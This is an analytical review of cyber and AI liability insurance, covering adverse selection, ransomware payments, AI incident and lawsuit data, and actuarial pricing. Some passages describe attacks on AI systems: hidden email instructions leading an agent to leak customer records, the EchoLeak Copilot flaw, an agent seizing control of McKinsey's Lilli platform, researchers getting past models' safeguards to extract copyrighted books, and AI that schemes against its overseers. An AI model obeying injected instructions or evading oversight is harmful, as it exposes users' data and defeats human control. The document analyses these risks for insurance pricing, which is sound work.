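A German comparison seems to show that insurance improves security. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that cyber-insured companies' losses rose by around 70 per cent over four years, while the economic damage from cybercrime rose by 250 per cent. Allianz attributes the difference to insured companies' greater awareness of the risk, the conditions they had to meet to get cover, and help from insurers.

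The page attributes the comparison only to "insurance industry figures", and the two numbers may well measure different things. The best-known estimate of damage to the German economy, a survey by the industry group Bitkom, put the total at almost €300 billion in 2025 (Escritt, *Cyber attacks cost German economy 300 billion euros in past year*). Euro Security's *Economic Security 2025* notes that only about 70 per cent of that total comes directly from cyberattacks. If Allianz's 250 per cent relies on a figure like this, the damage counted includes stolen trade secrets and other harm that a cyber policy would often not cover.

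Policy limits alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a typical serious incident cost €600,000 at the start and €2.1 million four years later, an increase of 250 per cent. Under a policy with a €1 million limit, an insurer would pay €600,000 for the first and €1 million for the second, an increase of 67 per cent. If Allianz's figure counts what insurers paid, insured companies might have been no safer than other companies.

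Advantageous selection could help explain the gap too. In a survey of about 1,200 German companies, ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* found that almost half had cyber insurance and that larger ones were more likely to have it. Larger companies can usually afford better security, with or without a policy. Insurers that began refusing badly protected applicants would also have ended up with safer customers, even if no company had improved its security. A few huge losses in one year's survey can also greatly change an estimate for the whole economy. So this comparison is weak evidence on whether insurance makes companies more or less careful.

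### Ransoms and the criminals who set them

With ransomware, the criminal can also respond to the insurance. A gang that knows its victim is insured may demand a larger ransom, and the victim may have less reason to refuse.

Marsh replied to this criticism in Insurance Journal's *How Cyber Insurance Supports the Fight AGAINST Ransomware* (2019). It said that the customer, not the insurer, decides whether to pay, and that if the customer refuses, the insurer still pays for recovering the network and for lost income. But insurance can change the customer's decision. Suppose the ransom is $1.5 million, and refusing would cost $1.2 million in recovery and $400,000 in customers who leave during the longer outage. An uninsured company saves only $100,000 by paying, so it might well refuse on principle. If a policy covers the ransom and the recovery but not the lost customers, paying saves the company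 $400,000. The insurer would rather it refused, because recovery is $300,000 cheaper than the ransom.

The best evidence on ransom payments comes from the Netherlands. Meurs and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, studied several hundred attacks, most of them reported to the Dutch police. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who did pay paid about 2.8 times as much. Insurance may not have caused the whole difference, because insured companies may differ in other ways, such as how much each day of disruption costs them. Victims who report to the police may also be unusual. Still, the result fits reports of gangs searching victims' files for insurance certificates.

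Insurers can also push ransom payments down by supplying negotiators. Willis's claims data, reported in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), show an average demand of $3.8 million and an average payment of $1.5 million. We cannot tell how much of that difference is due to insurance without the same figures for uninsured victims, because gangs may ask for more when they expect to bargain. Baker and Shortland (2023) interviewed people in the industry for *Insurance and enterprise*, which emphasises how insurers reduce losses after an attack, partly because strict underwriting would have held back their own business as well as their customers'.

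Marsh found that attacks did not rise after companies bought insurance, which suggests that gangs were not choosing insured victims much more often, at least among companies with under $1 billion in revenue. But this finding cannot show whether insurance made ransomware more common overall. If payments by insured victims finance attacks on everyone, attacks on insured and uninsured companies rise together, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase. This may be the largest harm cyber insurance has done, and nobody has measured it well.

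### How strong is the evidence?

| Effect | Strength of evidence | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier companies are likelier to buy | Shown in one large US broker's data, with some support from a tax reform | Unknown |
| Safe companies leave until the market collapses | Contradicted by growth while prices rose | None visible at market level |
| Insured companies become less careful | Two before-and-after comparisons found no sign of it, and one weaker study suggests it | Probably small on balance, but poorly measured |
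| Careless insurers attract worse customers | Inferred from gaps in loss ratios | Unknown, since luck and pricing could explain much of the gap |
| Insured victims pay larger ransoms | Found in Dutch data, but the cause is uncertain | About 2.8 times as much |
| Ransom cover increases attacks on everyone | Inferred from criminals' incentives | Unmeasured |

There is better evidence for adverse selection than for moral hazard. Riskier companies sought out cyber insurance, and insurers mostly failed to charge them for the extra risk, but low limits and general price rises kept the business going. Moral hazard is hard to rule out. If insurance had doubled the risk of an incident, a large broker's records would probably have shown it, but a 10% increase could easily have gone unnoticed. The records also come from companies that often had to improve their security before anyone would insure them.

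## What loss data exist for AI deployments, and can insurers price without more?

Cyber insurers have collected claims for more than two decades, yet their records still don't show how large most effects are. Insurers of AI deployments have far less data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price cover for AI agents, but it assumes the size of the losses because nobody has a systematic claims history for agents. Insurers do have a public record of AI accidents and lawsuits, but it is more useful for learning what can go wrong than for working out how often it happens or what it costs.

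### Many incidents, few deployers

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds come from an OECD monitor that gathers news reports. The count includes harms of every kind. In one entry, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. This threatened the sites' income, but the harm is hard to match to any policy a deployer might buy.

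Many of the recorded incidents also involve deliberate misuse. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries in one of these databases, and about half now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Fraud and scams made up a growing share between 2021 and 2025. An insurer might cover the victim of a faked phone call, but not the fraudster who used AI to make it.

Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers rarely appear. Yet Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), an article on a report by Gallagher Re, MIT and the AI insurer Testudo, says that companies using other firms' AI tools bear most of the risk. Testudo benefits if such companies worry about that risk, but both claims could be true. If the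 travel company's agent promises refunds by mistake, the company may pay them without any news report or lawsuit.

Insurers probably already have records of some deployers' losses. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters see AI claims emerging, and losses rising, in professional liability cover for lawyers. Law firms that use AI are deployers, and these claims are made under policies they already held. An insurer that records such a claim as ordinary malpractice will struggle to find it later when pricing AI risk.

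It can also be hard to tell who the deployer was. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the same incidents, and the models agreed less often about deployers than about providers. One database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers of that system.

Lawsuits ought to be easier to count, but the totals vary enormously.

| What the count covers | Number | Period |
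|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits related to generative AI, in the Gallagher Re report | Over 700 | 2020–2025 |
| AI-related suits by US consumers, cited by Trout and colleagues | About 800 | 2025 alone |
| Suits over generative AI and similar systems, filtered by Trout and colleagues from a university database | 173 | 2023–2025 |

These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because one gives more suits for a single year than another gives for six. CSIS cites Testudo's data for a 978 per cent rise in cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. If the total was just over 700 in 2025, it was about 65 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, so the data probably use a broad definition of generative AI lawsuits. The number of suits has grown, but the 978 per cent figure is not reliable enough to use in a pricing formula.

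Many of the suits also concern how companies built their models. Copyright cases dominated the disputes that the consulting firm J.S. Held was tracking in mid-2026 (J.S. Held, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge*, 2026). By October the firm saw litigation shifting towards how systems behave after deployment (Carolino, *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*, 2026). If that continues, deployers will be easier to find in the data.

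### Why the databases rarely give dollar losses

Most entries in incident databases begin with a news story, so the databases record what journalists found interesting. Trout and colleagues describe two opposing biases. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while failures that have become routine attract fewer. They suspect that under-reporting is now by far the larger bias.

Companies seldom supply the missing data. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents themselves. In half of the 1,901 incidents they examined at companies that must tell US investors about important risks, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, before or after the incident. Filings covered the type of risk more often, in 67 per cent of cases, for the failures an insurer would care about most, such as errors and security attacks.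 But an insurer cannot work out how many mistakes an AI system made from a warning that it might make them.

Trout and colleagues know of few if any public entries that give an exact cost. Reporters usually write the story before anyone has totalled the cost, and the company has little reason to publish it later. Many lawsuits settle out of court, and others take years. The AI Incident Database's *Generative AI systems* page lists a case from October 2025 in which the US Food and Drug Administration cited a Michigan drugmaker for using AI agents to draft manufacturing records without adequate review. An underwriter should ask about this kind of failure by a deployer, but to price it, an insurer would need to know how much the company spent on lawyers and repeated work, and how much it lost in sales.

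Court opinions do not supply the missing loss data either. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal opinions, found that the AI harms that reach a judgment differ from those in incident records. Generative AI was the technology at issue in only about 13 per cent of the relevant opinions.

The most serious omission is that the databases do not count companies where nothing went wrong. An insurer that knows of 50 bad refund promises made by AI agents still needs to know whether 500 or 500,000 companies were running similar agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* therefore uses outside loss records only to check the likely size of losses, not to estimate their frequency.

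### From CAD 812 to $1.5 billion

Known losses range from the CAD 812 that Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit. Some of the cases in between are more relevant to a deployer than the Anthropic settlement.

| Case | Amount | Could a deployer face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates the refund rules | CAD 812 | Yes, Air Canada was one |
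| Google's AI search feature makes false claims about a solar company | Tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts | Yes, if it publishes AI-written statements about other businesses |
| Families sue over deaths linked to AI systems | Perhaps millions or tens of millions each | Yes, if people rely on its chatbot for advice or company |
| Authors sue Anthropic over its training data | $1.5 billion | Very unlikely, unless it trains its own models |

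The two middle amounts come from Trout and colleagues, and the one for deaths is their guess at future settlements. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the Anthropic settlement the largest in copyright history and explains that it arose from the text developers need to train models. A travel company that rents a finished model does not collect that text.

Mixing the two kinds of company would distort any estimate of losses. In a set of 249 lawsuits, one settlement of $1.5 billion adds about $6 million to the average, even if the other 248 cost nothing. An insurer that used that average to price cover for deployers would charge far too much. If it used Air Canada's loss instead, it would collect too little premium to pay a death claim.

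### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries have a traditional answer to how much data is enough. Suppose claims arrive independently and an insurer expects n of them. The actual number will typically differ from n by about √n, which is a relative error of 1/√n. To have a 90 per cent chance of being within 5 per cent of the true frequency, the insurer needs

1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

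If 2 per cent of policyholders claim each year, this takes about 54,000 policy-years (one policy-year is one company insured for one year). The insurer with 1,000 customers in the earlier example would need 54 years to collect that much data.

AI systems change much faster than that. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use at about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. They also note that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. Collecting 1,082 claims within one eight-month cycle would take about 81,000 policyholders. Coalition, the cyber insurer with 100,000 customers and about 1,500 incidents a year, would reach 1,082 in under nine months, but CSIS describes the policies that expressly cover AI as boutique products.

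Estimating the average cost of a claim is harder. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is five times the average, as in the earlier cyber example, the insurer needs 26 times as many claims to estimate its total losses equally well, which is about 28,000 claims, or 1.4 million policy-years. It would need even more to compare sectors or safeguards.

However, 5 per cent is a demanding target, and relaxing it helps a great deal.

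| Acceptable error | Claims needed | Policy-years at a 2% claim rate | Time with 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,082 | 54,100 | 54 years |
| 10% | 271 | 13,500 | 14 years |
| 25% | 43 | 2,200 | 2 years |
| 50% | 11 | 540 | 6 months |

An insurer that can accept a 25 per cent error in frequency could know enough after about two years. Although that is still three of Trout and colleagues' cycles, estimating frequency is no longer hopeless.

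Insurers can also give partial weight to their own data. Under a common rule, that weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082. Suppose an insurer first estimates a claim rate of 2 per cent, then sees 30 claims from 1,000 customers, a rate of 3 per cent. The weight is √(30 ÷ 1,082), or about 17 per cent, so the new estimate is 0.17 × 3 + 0.83 × 2, or about 2.2 per cent.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) extends this sort of blending to driverless cars that move into a new city. It adds a measure of how similar the driving conditions are, and tests the method by predicting each city from the others. An AI insurer could likewise give old claims more weight if a new model behaves much like the last one. But someone has to measure the similarity, and a new model may fail in ways that the old one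 never did.

### Are incidents becoming rarer?

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They made one index of incidents and one of usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared them in 2025.

The incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's figures on harmful content, and Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported content. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending has double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

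From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose to 3.8 times their initial level and usage to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. Leaving out any one data series gives a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent. Of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two series, 44 showed a clear decline.

These checks show that the result does not depend on any single series, but they cannot remove a bias that several series share. Trout and colleagues list many problems. They have only three yearly points, and several series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm with misuse that the companies stopped. Nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, which have good reason not to disclose failures. If the share of incidents that reached the database had fallen by 80 per cent, the series based on it would show an 80 per cent improvement with no change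 in safety.

The one comparison within a single company is less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation measure grew 5.1 times while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so the measure fell by only about 12 per cent per message. The true fall could be larger if detection improved, because better detection raises the measure. On balance, AI has probably become safer per unit of use, but how much safer is unknown.

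Even a real 80 per cent fall would not make policies cheaper. A policy normally covers a company for a year, however much it uses AI. If the travel company's usage had grown as fast as the index, it would still have almost four times as many incidents as in 2023. For this reason, Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should vary with usage.

### Pricing from human errors, judgement and tests

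An insurer without claims data can start from what similar human mistakes cost. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that gives bad financial advice or defames somebody creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. This seems right for the cost of one mistake, but human mistakes are a worse guide to how many an agent will make, because an agent can repeat an error in thousands of conversations before anybody notices. Trout and colleagues also warn that agents often fail silently and keep producing plausible wrong answers, while a confused employee might ask a colleague.

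Expert judgement can fill some gaps. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, argues that claims history is "inherently backward-looking". It examines how a system is built and controlled, and follows trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. Such judgements are difficult to check before claims arrive, and they may be overconfident. In the Lloyd's survey, nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported mature governance of its agents. The two surveys asked different people about different standards, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

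The most distinctive substitute for loss data is to test the system and treat the results as a failure rate. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusting for safeguards, sector and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Ordinary tests estimate how often the system fails in normal use. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, shows how bad a failure could be.

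Suppose testers run 2,000 realistic conversations with the travel company's agent and find four false refund promises, a rate of 0.2 per cent. With 500,000 conversations a year, the company should expect about 1,000 false promises, though sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 270 and 2,560. If there are 1,000, and 5 per cent of the customers who receive them insist on a refund averaging $400, the yearly cost is $20,000.

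The 5 per cent is the weak point, because testing the agent cannot establish it. If the true share were 1 per cent, the cost would be $4,000, and if it were 20 per cent, $80,000. More testing would reduce only the uncertainty about how often the agent makes false promises. Even a test with no failures would not rule them out, since a true rate of 0.15 per cent, or 750 false promises a year, would produce that result about one time in twenty.

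Tests are therefore better for ranking customers than for setting the overall price. If one agent fails ten times as often as another in the same job, an insurer can reasonably charge its deployer more without knowing how many failures become claims. To set the general level of prices, the insurer still needs some claims data, or it must accept that its prices may be wrong for a while.

### How nuclear insurers managed

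Nuclear power is the usual precedent for pricing a dangerous technology with very little data. US insurers reportedly worked from an early estimate of one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years. For a policy with a hypothetical limit of $100 million, that rate implies an expected loss of up to $250,000 per reactor each year, before expenses and the cost of capital.

Nuclear accidents are so rare that it is almost impossible to establish whether insurers priced them accurately, though Trout and colleagues call the pricing "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s. One accident in 500 reactor-years, for instance, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from once in about 90 reactor-years to once in about 20,000. It is safer to call the pricing workable. In his earlier article, Trout reports that nuclear insurance has been profitable and that insurers have gradually kept more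 of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

Conditions were unusually favourable for nuclear insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, and the government covered losses above a certain level. Insurers formed a pool with a monopoly on some of the required cover, and limits on their payouts protected them from the worst disasters. If the pool overestimated the risk, operators could not go uninsured, and no rival could win the business with a lower estimate. The pool also sent engineers to inspect plants, and safety reports could change a premium by as much as 40 per cent.

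Trout's other case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with risks they have thought about, even when they cannot measure them. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some found in court that their exclusions did not protect them. AI insurers can anticipate errors such as a wrong refund, but their questionnaires will, almost by definition, omit the risks they have not thought about.

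### Charging for ignorance, and winning by mistake

Trout notes that insurers usually price new risks high at first, partly by adding a charge for their uncertainty, called an ambiguity loading. Adding customers evens out random variation in losses, but does not reduce the insurer's uncertainty about the average loss.

In the opening example, with 1,000 customers and a known claim rate of 2 per cent, the insurer's capital cost was $660 per policy. If the true rate is instead equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent, the expected loss is still $10,000 per policy, but the capital cost rises to about $1,640 because every policy may be underpriced at once. Expanding to 100,000 customers would cut the capital cost to $66 if the rate were known to be 2 per cent, but only to about $1,500 if it were still uncertain.

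An ambiguity loading of this size adds about 6 per cent to the premium, which most buyers would probably tolerate. The loading could also shrink quickly as claims data came in. With 1,000 customers, the insurer would expect about 10 claims in a year if the claim rate were 1 per cent and 30 if it were 3 per cent, so it could usually tell which rate was right. This works only if claims arrive promptly and the technology stays roughly the same, and AI liability may meet neither condition.

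Competition, however, pushes prices down. Suppose five insurers estimate the $10,000 expected loss independently, each from 16 past claims, so that their errors have a standard deviation of 25 per cent. Their estimates are right on average, but the customer picks the cheapest quote, and the lowest of the five estimates will average about $7,100. Adding the same $5,660 for expenses, capital and profit as before, the winner charges $12,760 for a policy that costs $14,000 in claims and expenses. The insurer that most underestimates the risk tends to win the business, a problem known as the winner's curse. It can arise even when the customer has no hidden information, and audits would reduce it only by improving the insurers' estimates.

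If all five insurers understand the problem and add about $2,900 to their estimates, the winner earns its normal profit on average. With ten insurers, each would need to add about $3,800. Better data help more. If each insurer had 400 past claims, the lowest of five estimates would average $9,400. Sharing claims would also help, although insurers that rely on the same bad figures will all make the same mistake, as may have happened to the early cyber insurers that copied one another's prices.

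Some insurers may choose to charge too little. Trout points out that in a competitive new market, a low price wins customers and their claims data. The insurer accepts losses in exchange for the data and sets low limits on cover to keep those losses affordable. For a deployer, this could mean a few years of cheap cover followed by a sharp price rise, as happened to buyers of cyber insurance after 2019.

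## Do the cyber results carry over to organisations deploying AI?

Many writers on AI insurance use cyber insurance as a guide. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. That figure looks too high, since Trout and colleagues put cyber premiums worldwide at about $16 billion. But the market has still grown, which is a fair reason to expect that insurers will find some way to sell AI cover.

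Cyber insurance is a weaker guide to how hidden information will affect cover for AI deployers. In cyber insurance, riskier companies were more likely to buy cover, insurers seldom charged them for the extra risk, and there was little sign that insured companies became careless. Whether AI deployers will behave the same way depends on what they know, what insurers can see, who controls the risk, how much similar companies differ, and how often attackers cause the losses.

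### What a deployer knows about its own risk

Adverse selection requires buyers to know something about their risk before they buy. Dingchen Ning found that cyber insurance customers tended to apply after an incident or a fall in their security score, so they did have some of this knowledge.

The travel company knows what its agent may do without approval, which can greatly affect the risk. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes inside the company. An agent with all three might read an email containing hidden instructions and send customers' records to whoever wrote it. The travel company's agent has all three if it reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings and sends replies. A competitor's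 agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send has two. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix this kind of design before they look for insurance.

Both companies know which design they chose, but they may not know how often the model will misread a refund rule. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an Accenture survey in which only 20 per cent of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI against cyber risks. Watching the system may not remove this uncertainty. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide by the insurer Chubb for its customers, warns that AI makes it harder to explain why a system acted as it did.

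A deployer with this partial knowledge is easier to insure than one that knows everything. Suppose half of all agents act alone, the other half only write drafts, and the model suits the job in half of each group.

| | Model suits the job | Model does not suit the job | What the deployer expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Agent writes drafts | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

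Deployers know which row they are in but not which column. An insurer that charged everyone the average of $9,000 would lose the deployers in the second row unless they were willing to pay three times their expected loss. If it asked one question to find out each deployer's row, and got truthful answers, it could charge $15,000 in the first row and $3,000 in the second. Some deployers in each row would still be five times as risky as others, but this wouldn't drive anyone out, because deployers wouldn't know which column they were in.

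Deployers can also learn about their own risk quickly. A cyber customer may go years without an incident, whereas the travel company can read thousands of its agent's conversations within a few months. The deployers that do this are probably the more careful ones, so they are also the most likely to find that they are paying too much. When a company buys its first AI policy, its information advantage over the insurer therefore seems weaker than in cyber insurance, but it could well be stronger by the first or second renewal.

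### What insurers can see

In the survey mentioned earlier, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, asked its members about 65 ways AI might cause an insured loss. Underwriters gave 94 per cent of the responses. Many said the questions were hard to answer because insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

The underwriters were still fairly confident in customers' safety procedures. In 45 per cent of responses, they judged the procedures good enough to make the risk acceptable in most cases. In another 37 per cent, they judged them good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18 per cent they called them inadequate. For the scenario in which professionals give clients wrong advice because of AI, 89 per cent thought the procedures adequate, although a third did not know whether customers tested their AI properly. No scenario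 drew more than 19 responses, so 89 per cent is at most 17 people.

The survey collected opinions and no claims data, so it is poor evidence of how well deployers manage AI. It is better evidence about insurers, who had formed a favourable view of their customers on very little evidence. Some insurers have since begun to look more closely. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and now insures its performance.

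Insurers cannot simply reuse the checks they developed for cyber risk. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls would not have helped in most AI incidents. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard control, such as multi-factor authentication or software patching, would plausibly have prevented or materially reduced the harm. She concluded that none would have done so in 329 cases (about 92 per cent) and that such controls would have helped only partly in the other 28. Kenneally runs DLTASKOP, which aims to give underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in showing that the existing checks fall short.

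Her basic point is right. Multi-factor authentication can establish who logged in, but it cannot stop an agent from promising a refund that the company does not give. The 92 per cent figure is less reliable, because it depends on Kenneally's own judgements and on public reports, which include many harms that have little to do with a deployer's systems. The 357 cases also leave out every attack that cyber controls stopped. And the figure does not measure whether controls designed for AI, such as output filters or a cap on refunds, would help.

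Some insurers also worry that they will be unable to examine the model itself. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports a warning from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges cover for insurers. Gallagher Re's main example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to approved partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Gallagher Re's Pocock says in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Pocock adds that without independent tests, insurers may charge for their uncertainty rather than for the risk.

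This matters mainly for the few companies that get early access to such models. The travel company can only rent a model on general sale, and an insurer's testers can rent the same one. Outsiders can sometimes test restricted models too. Global Reinsurance notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Mythos and published its findings.

At present, insurers probably see less of a customer's AI than cyber insurers see of its network, because an external scan cannot show what an internal agent is allowed to do. Insurers could narrow this information gap considerably by asking more questions.

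### Care split between the deployer and the provider

A cyber insurer worries mainly about its customer's precautions, but an AI insurer also has to worry about the model provider. The customer chooses the AI agent's instructions, permissions and human checks, while the provider trains the model, filters some of its outputs and decides when to replace it.

| Fact about the agent | Travel company | Model provider | How an insurer might find out |
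|---|---|---|---|
| Which refunds need an employee's approval | Knows | Can partly infer it from usage | Ask, then inspect the settings |
| Whether employees read what they approve | Has some idea | Does not know | Difficult without a visit or detailed records |
| Whether the provider's content filter is on | Knows | Knows | Ask either company |
| What the latest model update changed | Knows what the provider announced | Knows most | Test the agent again |
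| How often the agent makes false promises | Knows if it has checked | Does not know the refund rules | Test the agent |

Customers can weaken a provider's precautions by fine-tuning its model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned three large models, two of them through the providers' commercial services, on books by particular authors. Fine-tuning caused the models to recall copyrighted text word for word when given plot summaries of other books by those authors. A provider could therefore test its model thoroughly and still not know how it will behave after a customer has modified it. But many deployers never fine-tune a model, so they don't face this risk.

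The provider can change the system too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran similar tests on models from four companies between mid-August and mid-September 2025. By late November, one of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no longer available in Anthropic's interface. So an insurer that tests a deployer's agent in January may be insuring a different model by December.

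An insurer that watches only the results can draw the wrong conclusion when both companies change at once. Suppose the travel company's agent makes 1,000 false promises a year and employees catch 80 per cent of them, so 200 reach customers. The provider then releases a better model that makes only 500. The travel company relaxes its checks, and its employees now catch only 70 per cent. The number reaching customers still falls to 150, so the insurer might give the company a discount, even though only 100 would have got through if employees had still caught 80 per cent.

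After a loss, the insurer may want to know whether the model or the deployer was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest sending the same request to the model without the deployer's software, to see whether the error recurs. They warn that the cause is often impossible to establish without proper logs. A model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so one rerun would prove little.

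Cyber insurers have a version of this problem, because their customers depend on software vendors and cloud companies. But a deployer seems to depend more closely on its provider, because it rents the model that makes the decisions. The premise that insurers cannot see all the care that matters is therefore stronger here than in cyber insurance. Less of the problem is moral hazard in the usual sense, however, because some of the hidden care is the provider's. The travel company's policy may make the travel company careless, and a discount may make it careful again, but neither has much effect on the provider, which isn't a party to the policy.

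### Do similar deployments differ enough to matter?

Differences in customers' risk that an insurer can't see do little damage if they are small. Some were large in cyber insurance, where Coalition's customers with one type of exposed device were five times as likely to claim as those without one. Nobody has comparable claims data for AI deployments.

Trout and colleagues rely partly on experiments in which Ahmed and colleagues tried to make four commercial models reproduce copyrighted books. The results for one popular novel varied widely.

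| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Trout and colleagues say that the models were of similar age and ability, and they attribute the differences largely to safeguards. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the figures come from one run per model, with different settings for each. Ahmed and colleagues decline to compare the models' overall risk, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. It is also unclear which model an insurer should prefer. Claude reproduced the most text, but only after the researchers had defeated its safeguards, whereas Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, which an ordinary user might make.

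More importantly for deployers, the experiment compares providers. If two travel companies both used GPT-4.1, they would share whatever protection the model had, and an insurer could find out about it by asking which model they used. Adverse selection comes from the differences that remain among customers who look alike to the insurer.

Those differences are probably large. Some defences against hidden instructions keep the agent's commands separate from the text it reads, which Trout and colleagues say gives firm guarantees. Others only look for suspicious wording, and an inventive enough attacker can get past them. Two companies could therefore both truthfully tell an insurer that they have a defence, even if one is much better protected than the other.

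Survey evidence is harder to interpret. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13 per cent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls on their AI. How strongly this suggests that access controls work depends on how many of the other companies had them. If half did, companies without access controls were about 25 times as likely to suffer a breach. If 3 per cent did, companies with and without them were equally likely to suffer one.

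This premise looks about as strong for AI deployments as it does for cyber insurance. Similar deployments probably differ a lot in risk, but nobody can estimate by how much until insurers have claims data linked to the safeguards each organisation used.

### Fewer attackers, more accidents

Nearly every cyber incident that leads to a claim is deliberate, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. AI, however, can cause a loss without an attacker. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can do harm by giving a false answer even when it is working as designed.

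Accidents are easier to insure than attacks for two reasons. First, accidents don't change in response to defences, so a test of ordinary use should stay informative until the system or its users change, whereas the result of an attack depends on how hard the attacker tries. A safeguard that fails once in 5,000 attempts may rarely fail by accident, but an attacker can automate 5,000 attempts. Second, an accident involves no criminal who can demand more from an insured victim. A refund promised by mistake does not get bigger because the company is insured, although a customer who sues may well ask about its insurance policy.

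Deployed AI systems still face attackers, however. Leung and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions take effect without the user clicking on anything. Trout and colleagues list a case in which an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours the agent could read and change the platform's database, including the instructions that governed the AI. Trout makes a further exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators, since such a system could itself adapt to its overseers.

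Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents should be easier to predict, but they doubt that insurers will benefit much, because AI changes so fast. They expect past losses to be a useful guide only in narrow areas where companies have used AI for some time. Their example in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) is driverless car crashes, which are public and frequent enough to count. Their doubt applies mainly to predictions from old claims, and less to an insurer that tests the current system every few months. The premise that losses come from adversaries who adapt is therefore weaker for AI, at least for deployers whose agents mostly deal with honest customers.

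### Will AI insurers fall back on size and sector?

Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI insurers will base prices on a company's size and industry, as cyber insurers did. Such prices may keep insurers solvent, they argue, but customers will learn that spending on safety doesn't lower their premiums. Most insurers lack the expertise to assess an AI system, and outside experts are expensive. An insurer that insists on a thorough assessment risks losing customers, because they and their brokers will press for something quick and unobtrusive. Even a willing insurer may not know what to require, since experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers will end up demanding symbolic safeguards that help in court without making anybody safer.

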